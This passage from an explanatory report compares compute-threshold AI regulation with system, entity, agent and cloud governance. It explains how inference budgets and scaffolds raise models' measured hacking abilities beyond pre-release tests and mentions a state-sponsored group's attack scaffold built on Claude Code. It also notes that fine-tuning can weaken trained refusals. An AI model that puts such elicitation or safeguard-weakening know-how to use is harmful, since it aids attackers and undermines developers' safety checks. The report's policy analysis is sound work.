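# Regulating AI through systems, organisations, agents and cloud providers instead of models

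## What is model-level AI regulation, and what are the four alternatives?

Model-level AI regulation applies rules to an AI model because of some property of the model itself, most often the amount of computing power used to train it. The European Union's AI Act and recent laws in California, New York and Illinois all single out the most capable models in this way. Lawmakers can also regulate the finished product that contains a model, the company behind it, software agents that act with little supervision, or the cloud companies whose data centres run the models. Researchers call these approaches system, entity, agent and cloud governance. Most people who propose them want to use them alongside model-level rules.

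### One coding assistant, three companies

Suppose a laboratory trains a large language model, a neural network that produces text and computer code. The *model* is the trained network, which consists of an architecture and weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how an input becomes an output. The model alone is of little use to a customer. Another company pays for access to it and builds a coding assistant. This company writes the standing instructions, connects the model to a code editor and a terminal, stores notes so that the assistant can resume a project, and adds filters that block some requests. Engineers call the software around the model a *scaffold*. The model, scaffold and safeguards, offered to customers as one product, make up a *system*.

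Now suppose a customer asks the assistant to find out why a payment page keeps failing. The assistant reads forty files, draws up a plan, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again, all without anyone watching. When it works like this, it is an *agent*, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools with little supervision. It is the same product as before, and the term "agent" describes the freedom its user has given it.

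The third company, the *cloud provider*, owns the data centre where the model runs and rents out the computing power. An *entity* is an organisation that develops or deploys models and systems, in this case the laboratory and the start-up. In practice these roles often overlap, and one company may train the model, sell the assistant and own the data centre.

The distinction between model and system matters when someone has to decide who broke the law. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for each. European Commission guidance, quoting the Act's recitals, describes models as essential components of systems, but says they become systems only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Definitions elsewhere are less consistent. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and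 policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and its near-synonyms and 43 of "AI model", and found the boundary between the two often ambiguous. As in the coding example, they propose that trained parameters and architecture form the model, and that a system adds other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

Two of their cases show why it matters whether a problem lies in the model or in the application built on it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, an application built on a language model, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because the parts they had added led the model to produce the material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. The authority lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures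 to the service, but Sun and colleagues observe that the data may already have been embedded in the model, where changes to the service could not affect it.

### Training compute and the thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. It is a total, like the fuel burned on a whole journey, and says nothing about speed. A common rule of thumb for a standard language model puts it at roughly six operations for every parameter (that is, every weight) and every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data:

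training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer chooses both numbers in advance, so it can tell before training starts whether the model will exceed a legal compute threshold.

This imaginary model would be above the line in Europe and below it in the United States. The European Commission's *Article 51* (online text as of July 2026) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model is classified as one "with systemic risk", which brings extra duties. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company may challenge the presumption by trying to show from the model's actual capabilities that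 the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, without a new law.

The American threshold is ten times higher. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA legislation archive as *California SB 53* (2025), covers any "frontier model", meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computing power customers use to run the finished model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figure, as does a new Illinois law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports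 that the governor signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

None of the three state definitions lets a regulator designate a model below the threshold, as the Commission can. California lawmakers had earlier tried two ways of making a fixed threshold less rigid. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* traces the 10^26 figure through President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill's May 2024 version also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model of that year, which would have kept strong models covered as training methods grew more efficient. The final version dropped that clause and covered a newly trained model only if its training had also cost more than $100 million,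 so models would have fallen outside the law as computing grew cheaper. SB 53 has neither provision. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition every year from 2027, and leaves any change to the legislature.

### Triggers and duties

Every rule of this kind has a *trigger*, the test that decides who or what the rule covers, and *duties*, which are what the people responsible must do. The trigger and the duties can concern different things, and much confusion about "model-level" laws comes from treating them as one.

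SB 53, for example, applies to companies that train, or start to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, so its trigger is a fact about a model. Some of the duties also concern the model. When releasing one, the developer must publish its intended uses and any restrictions on them. But the heavier duties apply to the organisation and continue between releases. They fall on developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, so this second trigger is a fact about the company. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal governance, the protection of unreleased weights against both staff and outsiders, and the dangers of using the company's models in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must also send the state a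 summary of any assessment of those in-house dangers.

The New York and Illinois laws follow the same pattern. New York also requires disclosure of who owns the developer. Illinois also requires annual independent audits, the first such requirement in the United States according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The trigger limits the duties to the laboratory, however far they extend inside it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) states that companies which only use, host or build applications on other firms' models are not frontier developers under the New York law. In the coding example, the laboratory would carry every duty and the start-up and the cloud provider would carry none, whatever the assistant could do.

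### The four-part scheme

The division into system, entity, agent and cloud governance follows *Position*, a June 2026 preprint by Goemans, Altman and colleagues. Nine of its eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The affiliations matter a little because Google DeepMind trains frontier models, so model-level rules apply to it directly and it stands to gain if other companies take on part of the burden. But its parent company, Google, sells cloud services, so cloud governance would apply to Google too.

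The paper defines model-level governance as measures informed by a model's capability profile. These include the tests and safeguards that developers adopt voluntarily, as well as statutes with a compute trigger. The paper argues that such measures depend on the developer finding out, before release, what a model can do in other people's hands, and that this gets harder as more of the improvement comes from outside the model ("non-model gains"). The table gives the paper's definition of each alternative, with an example from the coding assistant.

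| Approach | What it governs | What it might mean for the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System governance | The systems that companies build on top of frontier models | The start-up tests the finished assistant for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards |
| Entity governance | The organisations that provide frontier models or systems | The laboratory, and perhaps the start-up, must have internal reporting channels and staff who answer for safety |
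| Agent governance | Delegation to AI agents, and interaction between them | The assistant has access to some files and accounts only, and carries an identifier that ties its actions to someone |
| Cloud governance | The cloud deployment of frontier models and systems | The host checks who its large customers are and looks for signs of misuse |

The four categories overlap, and differ mostly in what the regulator looks at first. For example, a limit on which accounts the assistant can open applies to an agent, but the start-up would build it into the system, and a regulator might enforce it against the start-up as an entity.

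Goemans and colleagues are concerned with products that are significantly more capable than their base model, such as a third-party coding assistant. Most products built on frontier models, such as language-learning apps and customer-service bots, add nothing to what the model can already do in dangerous fields, and they doubt that frontier safety duties for such products would be feasible or useful. They also treat societal resilience, a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, as a separate backstop for harm that the other measures fail to prevent.

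The paper says model-level rules should be "complemented rather than replaced". It acknowledges that the alternatives are far from ready, especially cloud governance, whose commercial, technical and legal feasibility nobody has yet investigated in depth. It mainly calls for research.

Use-based regulation is a further approach that is easy to confuse with system regulation. It applies to an AI product based on its purpose. The EU's "high-risk" category is an example, for which the European Commission points to a list of concrete uses in eight sensitive areas, including law enforcement. System regulation applies to the product as built, so it can cover a powerful coding assistant even if it isn't on any list of sensitive uses.

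### What model-level rules do well

Three tests let us compare these different kinds of rule. *Coverage* means which companies and products fall under a rule, and which dangerous ones stay outside it. *Enforceability* means whether an authority could discover a breach and act on it. *Weak points* are ways around the rule and burdens it places on people who pose no danger.

Model-level rules do better on these tests than their critics sometimes allow. Frontier training is so expensive that few companies attempt it, and a regulator therefore has few firms to watch. Toner and Fist, who drew on workshops that two Washington research centres held in 2023 with technical help from Microsoft and OpenAI staff, put the cost of the largest models of the time at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A compute threshold at that level exempts small developers almost automatically, because they cannot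 spend such sums. Many products use the same model, so a safeguard that the laboratory builds into it can protect people who use any of those products.

Another advantage of regulating models is that the laboratory can test a model and hold it back before any customer has it, whereas the start-up's assistant does not exist until the model is already in use. The laboratory can also work out in advance, using the arithmetic above, that the duties will apply, and prepare for them.

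Training compute is also easier to measure than danger. The developer can record it and an outsider can check it, whereas a regulator who wants to know whether a model is "dangerous" must first decide which tests count and how hard the testers should try. California's legislature evidently values outside verification, since SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider how easily parties other than the developer could verify any new definitions it recommends.

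Compute thresholds are convenient, but they use compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that definitions built on layered proxies tend to drift from their purpose, especially when better algorithms produce strong models below the threshold. Companies may also find ways to count their compute so that it stays under the threshold. Toner and Fist compare this to the American requirement to report financial transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. A legislature could fix some of these problems by adding a second test for which models are covered, as the EU has done, without changing the duties that apply.

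It is less clear how much of the danger still depends on the model. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the best-known cases in which a scaffold produced a large jump in ability used models at or near the frontier. One is Big Sleep, the Google DeepMind system that found a previously unknown software vulnerability. On that evidence, the laboratory remains the obvious place to intervene. They answer that the most capable systems may well stay at the frontier while the abilities available to everyone keep rising, so that more and more people can do serious harm with less than the best model.

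## Why might rules aimed at the model miss dangerous capabilities?

A laboratory that tests a model before release is trying to learn what other people will be able to do with it. In a process called *elicitation*, evaluators give the model tools, instructions and time, and see how far it gets. If someone later supplies better tools or more time, the same model may do things that the tests never found.

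Goemans and colleagues sort these non-model gains into three kinds. *Inference gain* comes from using more computing power while the model runs. *Systems gain* comes from better software around the model, or from fine-tuning it for a narrow job. *Asset gain* comes from access to something the developer and its testers lack, such as classified data. These gains often occur together. For example, an agent that looks for software flaws needs tools to recognise them and a lot of computing power to search many programs.

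The idea predates the laws described above. Davidson and colleagues argued for it in 2023 in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Caputo (2025) applied it to regulation in a working draft, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. He argued that almost every major AI rule then in force or in draft was based on the assumption that bigger training runs were the main source of progress. Caputo relied on reports that the latest big runs had disappointed their developers. Later measurements don't depend on whether those reports were right.

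### Inference gain: the same model with a bigger budget

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a finished model, and evaluators usually track it by counting the tokens the model reads and writes. A user can put more of it into one long attempt, in which the model explores, makes mistakes and corrects them, or run many separate attempts and keep the best.

A model that usually fails at a task can still be likely to succeed at least once if a user runs it many times. Suppose a model produces a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 5% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of fifty attempts works is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The user must also be able to tell which attempt worked. This is easy with an exploit, which either gives access to the target or doesn't, but much harder with medical advice.

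Evaluators could once ignore most of this, because models given extra time tended to lose track of what they were doing. That changed with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in late 2024. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests that AISI ran in parallel with Irregular, an AI security company. The tests used private hacking tasks and models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate.

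AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on narrow hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so testing with the smaller budget made the best models look about a year less advanced than they were. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to finish The Last Ones, a simulated network that would take a human expert around 20 hours.

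A developer could afford to correct much of this underestimation. AISI put the average cost of an attempt under its 50-million-token limit at around $10, and the maximum below $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's later hacking suite would cost about $3,500 per model. Underestimates at this scale come from test design, and a rule could require bigger testing budgets.

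Longer tasks are harder to test. AISI estimates, from work it has yet to publish in full, that an agent needs millions of tokens for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on simulated networks, its performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. A developer also has to stop testing at some point and release the model, while an attacker can wait for computing power to get cheaper.

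More computing power doesn't always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks outside security, with five attempts per task under each of two conditions. The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the one they allowed.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
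|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Results varied widely between models in the two large averages, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The software scores barely changed because evaluators already use generous budgets for software tasks. AISI's summary of the same research gives a gain of about 25% on these tasks, but that gain is measured from a baseline of 1 million tokens. HealthBench scores hardly changed even with about 600 times the usual budget.

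Feedback explains part of the pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly raised its score by 25.2 points when the testers told it whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. In hacking, the task itself provides that feedback. McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed AISI's hacking tasks, where the testers had told models when they succeeded, and found that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

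Defenders may gain less than attackers from a bigger budget. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with spending, but extra budget brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a set of defensive tasks. One defensive benchmark is weak evidence, but if the result holds elsewhere, cheaper inference will help attackers more than defenders.

### Systems gain: the same model with better software

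Much of the usefulness of the coding assistant in the earlier example comes from its scaffold. A scaffold can also assign different parts of a job to several copies of a model, or have one copy check another's work.

The developer cannot try every possible scaffold before release, and outsiders will keep inventing new ones afterwards. Goemans and colleagues add that others can copy a good design at almost no cost once it exists, whereas copying a frontier model would mean stealing its weights or paying for a training run. They expect simple additions, such as a standard prompt, to matter less as models improve, but elaborate systems may matter more because a stronger model can make better use of them. They point to the scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built on Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025.

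*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, shows how large the effect can be by comparing one model's scores in two harnesses. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long histories so that they still fit.

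GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, but those two runs used different reasoning settings. With both at maximum reasoning, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and with reasoning switched off they were 35.2% and 96.7%. Extra computing power doesn't explain the difference, because the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the games the model solved in both harnesses.

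Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported a similar effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed histories. OpenAI ran that test itself and had an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's later results support the finding. The choice of harness also distorted public comparisons between the models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, admits that it made the same mistake.

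OpenAI designed the settings that raised Astra's score and uses them in its own products, so its own tests could have included them. Astra's scores therefore don't prove that developers overlook what their models can do. An outside evaluator is more likely to overlook a capability. A regulator that ran every model through the same plain harness, for fairness, would have recorded 62.7% for Astra.

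The scores are also very weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Solving them doesn't show that a model could get through a defended network or help someone make a pathogen. A large harness effect on puzzles also doesn't imply an equally large one on hacking. Success in these games depends on remembering what you worked out twenty moves ago, so a harness that discards most of the model's reasoning handicaps it unusually heavily.

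For hacking, the evidence on scaffolds is weaker than the evidence on budgets. AISI says its simple scaffold understates what models could do with a stronger one, but gives no figure for the difference. In joint work with Irregular, AISI could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. The case that the system around a model greatly improves its hacking ability therefore depends mostly on demonstrations such as Big Sleep.

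### Assets, continual learning and widespread use

Asset gain is the hardest of the three to measure. A defence ministry might connect a model to a private collection of undisclosed software flaws, or an intelligence agency might give it classified weapons research. The developer cannot test these combinations because it doesn't have the material. Goemans and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues for evidence that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. But few organisations hold such assets, and most are governments, so the problem is narrower than the other two. A developer can invite national security agencies to help with its tests, though findings about one secret data set may not apply to another.

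Today's language models mostly stay fixed after release, partly because training on new material tends to erode old skills. If developers overcame that and made continual learning work, a model's weights would keep changing in use. This could accidentally weaken its safety training, or a malicious user could feed it harmful examples. The developer's earlier test results would then no longer apply to the model.

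Some risks appear only when many people use AI at once. If thousands of businesses rely on one model, they share its flaws. If trading agents respond to one another's trades, the effects of one bad decision could spread through a market, even if each agent behaved acceptably when tested alone. Goemans and colleagues also mention robots, where a false answer or a successful attempt to trick the model could cause a physical accident.

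### Why is training compute hard to count?

Even without any of these gains, a legal threshold requires a number, and the simple formula for training compute assumes one clean training run. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists the ways real training differs. Ball and Ramakrishnan have reason to emphasise these difficulties because they want laws to cover large AI companies instead of particular models, but the difficulties are real.

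Training often fails partway, and engineers go back to a saved copy and repeat the lost work. A developer might plan a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, below the American threshold of 10^26. If failures force it to repeat 15% of the work, the total rises to 1.035 × 10^26. The law then covers the model only if the repeated work counts. The same question arises when a developer tries an experimental technique that turns out to add nothing.

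Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models have written, and generating it also takes computing power. A regulator could attribute that compute to the new model, to the old one or to neither. Reinforcement learning has also complicated the accounting. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, once took about 99% of training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later training took 10% to 20%, and they expected that share to grow.

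If a model kept learning from its users after release, a law might have to count all the computing power used to run it. Any popular model would then eventually exceed the threshold, however weak it was. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company using a covered model to discover a far more efficient design, and then training a powerful successor below the threshold.

They accept that lawmakers could answer all these questions, but they worry that the answers would have to be very detailed and would differ between states. A model could then count as a frontier model in one state but not in another. Regulators would also have to audit training records to catch companies that chose favourable methods of counting.

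Thresholds based on training compute would miss some small reasoning models even if that compute were measured perfectly. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months of o1's release, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that the smaller model crossed 10^26 operations. The thresholds also exclude the compute people use to run a model after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's emerging voluntary approach, and found that none attaches any duty to this inference compute. Ansari also describes other ways to stay below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones.

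More and more models exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though the exact number is uncertain. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* put it at more than 30 in May 2026, citing second-hand a count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. A month earlier, Tech Jacks Solutions had given Epoch's figure as 12 "notable" models. The two counts may use different criteria, and neither is strong evidence. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

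The Commission has been considering changing the threshold for more than a year. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states on an update, and France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update, and in July the online text of the Act still gave 10^25.

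Raising the compute threshold would exempt models that are no longer exceptional and let regulators concentrate on fewer companies, but it would also exempt more of the small, efficient models that critics of compute thresholds worry about. Lowering it would cover more of these small models, but also more unexceptional ones and more companies. No single number can correct both errors, because models trained with the same amount of compute can differ widely in what they can do.

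### Does the base model still set the limit?

The main objection to this argument is that software and extra computing power can only bring out capabilities a model already has. Big Sleep and similar cases fit that view. If the objection is right, a laboratory that controls the best models still has control over the most dangerous capabilities.

In AISI's tests, newer models made better use of large budgets than older ones did with the same type of scaffold, so AISI concluded that the ability depends on the model. McFadyen and colleagues found an especially clear case in The Last Ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, stopped improving before the budget ran out, apparently because it could not do the rest of the task. A later version of Mythos Preview also levelled off, but at a high completion rate.

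*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares published scores for models grouped by training compute to estimate how much extra inference can make up for less training. At any given inference budget, models with more training compute scored higher. To reach 70% on GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with around 10^25 needed 111,300. The paper describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but its token counts give a ratio of about 14. By either figure, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes more than a tenfold increase in inference, and beyond some point extra tokens stop helping.

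Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough computing power at run time. If each tenfold saving in training takes 14 times as many tokens, this hundredfold saving would take about 200 times as many, provided the trade-off held over that range. The levelling-off that Ruiloba Portilla describes suggests that it often wouldn't.

His analysis is exploratory, and he did it on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement based on compute thresholds. The comparison mixes models of different ages from different companies, so better training methods may explain some of the apparent effect of compute. A cleaner comparison in the same study uses two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger took about nine times as much compute to train and scored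 higher on every benchmark at every inference budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's, though on another benchmark the smaller model gained more.

So the objection is largely right about the best systems. But Goemans and colleagues replied that other people may not need the best model to do serious harm. They cite a technique that let a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 match o3-mini at its high reasoning setting by combining and refining many of its own answers. Falling prices strengthen their case. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index falls about 73-fold a year. His other estimates range from 27-fold to an implausible 32,000-fold, but even at the lowest rate, a fourteenfold difference in cost would disappear within a year.

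Whether rules for frontier models are well targeted depends on the harm. If only the most capable system in the world could cause some catastrophe, they are, provided that the tests use realistic budgets and software. If a system a year or two behind the frontier could cause it, a rule for the newest models comes too late, and the number of people with access matters more.

A test with a fixed computing budget misses more of what a model can do with each generation, because newer models gain more from extra computing power. AISI estimated that progress in hacking over the past year was about 60% faster when it allowed 50 million tokens per task than when it allowed 2.5 million.

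Model-level rules can be adapted to address some of this. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers estimate what someone with a given amount of money and time could get out of a model, instead of looking for its absolute limit. They also want developers to retest released models when outsiders discover better techniques, and to forecast gains they cannot yet measure. AISI now tests models at several budgets and wants evaluators to publish the full curve of performance against budget instead of one score. Even with these changes, Goemans and colleagues doubt that a developer could anticipate everything its customers will build.

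## What does regulating the deployed system cover?

If a laboratory cannot foresee everything its customers will build, the law can give those customers duties of their own. The EU's AI Act already does this through its rules for finished AI systems, which are longer than its rules for models. Most of them apply to the company that sells a system and the organisation that uses it. But the Act selects systems by their purpose, so it imposes heavy duties for a product that ranks job applicants, even if it runs on a weak model, and very few for an agent that can rewrite a company's software.

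### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

Under the Act, the *provider* of an AI system is the company that develops or commissions it and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system in its work. The rules also bind companies outside the EU if they sell a system in the EU or if people there use its output.

The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products, such as lifts and toys, that already need an outside safety check under EU law. The others have a purpose on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, courts and elections. A system with a listed purpose can be exempt if it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material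 for a person to assess, but not if it profiles people.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as it is in use. The provider must check the data for errors and bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it and stop it. The system must also be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. Before selling the system, the provider must show that it meets these requirements, and for most listed uses the provider does this assessment itself. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents. Deployers have lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, and keep the logs. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

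None of these high-risk duties applies yet, so any claim about how well they work is a prediction. Those for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July and that the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to launch early.

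### A hiring tool and a coding agent under the Act

Suppose a software company builds a hiring tool on a laboratory's language model. The tool reads applications, scores each candidate and gives the employer a ranked list. Recruitment is on the list of sensitive uses, and the exemption for minor tasks doesn't apply because scoring candidates is profiling. The software company is the provider, so it has all the high-risk duties, although it did not train the model and may know little about the training data.

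The employer, as the deployer, needs someone who understands the tool well enough to overrule it, must keep the logs for at least six months, and must tell applicants that it is using the tool. If it also uses the tool on its own staff, for example in promotions, it must tell them and their representatives beforehand. The laboratory has no high-risk duties here, but as the provider of a general-purpose model, it must give the software company enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do.

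The coding assistant described earlier, which a start-up built on the same laboratory's model, works for hours without supervision. Software development is not on the list, and the Act has no separate category for agents, so the high-risk rules don't require the start-up to test whether the assistant can break into a network. The start-up must still make sure people know they are dealing with an AI where this isn't obvious.

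| Company | Hiring tool | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that trained the model | Documentation for companies that build on the model, and extra duties if the model has systemic risk | The same |
| Company that built the product | All the duties of a high-risk provider | Disclosure that the product is an AI, where this isn't obvious |
| Customer that uses the product | Human oversight, logs, and notice to applicants and staff | No high-risk duties unless the customer gives the agent a high-risk purpose |

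The start-up is still subject to other laws. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that EU data protection law applies if the start-up fine-tunes a model on personal data, and that the Cyber Resilience Act sets security standards for products with digital elements, including AI systems. Those standards concern the security of the product itself, and a coding agent that is secure against intruders could still be very good at attacking other people's computers.

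Treating the two products differently makes sense if the aim is to protect people from unfair or unsafe decisions. A biased hiring tool can harm thousands of applicants even if its capabilities are unremarkable. But the high-risk rules do little about the problem in the previous section, where software or extra computing power turns an ordinary model into a dangerous system.

### When a customer becomes a provider

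Companies can change roles under the Act. Anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, becomes its provider. So does anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants has probably become the provider of a hiring system, with all the duties the software company had in the example.

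The test is different for models. The Act does not settle who is responsible when one company modifies another's general-purpose model, so the European Commission addressed this in guidelines, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains. Under these guidelines, the modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

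Few companies will reach that level. The imaginary model in the first section took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a customer would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, to modify it. Williams and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, put the typical cost of fine-tuning below 1% of that of the original training. If computing power is proportional to cost, an ordinary fine-tuning project would have to be more than 30 times bigger to reach the level.

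A scaffold doesn't count, because building one involves no training. The start-up could greatly increase what the model can do and still be the provider of neither a model nor a high-risk system. The test is therefore a poor measure of whether a modification has made a model more dangerous, though it does spare thousands of small firms from rules meant for laboratories. Williams and colleagues note that the EU's AI Office expected the rules to cover very few downstream developers.

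Business arrangements may also change faster than the categories. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, argued that parts of the Act and its implementation risk locking in particular technologies and ways of doing business, even though AI supply chains are already complex and still changing. Hacker (2026) calls the legal implications of modified general-purpose models "highly uncertain".

### Where does the model end and the system begin?

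These rules assume that people can tell whether a change affects the model or only the system around it. The AI Act does not make this easy because it defines "general-purpose AI model" without first defining "AI model". Sun and colleagues found the same gap in many other documents. They traced most official definitions to a popular textbook by Russell and Norvig and to the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Later revisions of the OECD's definitions made the ambiguity worse.

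Sun and colleagues define the model as only the trained parameters and architecture. They applied this definition to each part of a modern language-model product, including its prompts, filters, fine-tuning adapters (small sets of extra weights) and document retrieval tools. By this definition, a company that fine-tunes a model changes the model, while one that writes a new prompt or adds a filter changes only the system.

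A safeguard can be part of the model or part of the system around it. A laboratory may train a model to refuse requests about chemical weapons, which puts the safeguard in the weights, or it may place a filter in front of the model. A customer who fine-tunes the model could weaken the trained refusal without affecting the filter, while someone who downloads the weights gets the refusal but not the filter.

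Sun and colleagues' definition would help an investigator identify the part that went wrong, but even with a clear boundary, a legislature would still have to decide who is responsible for it. The start-up, for example, might change the laboratory's model by fine-tuning it, yet use far too little computing power to become its provider under the Commission's guidelines.

Companies can also exploit the boundary. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition system from up to three billion images. When regulators objected on privacy grounds, Clearview replied that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of numerical face descriptions that it searched. The company could keep operating in most of the United States, but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that differences in privacy law mainly explain these outcomes, so the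 case shows how a company might use the distinction but is weak evidence that a better definition would have changed the outcomes.

### Duties for systems that add capability

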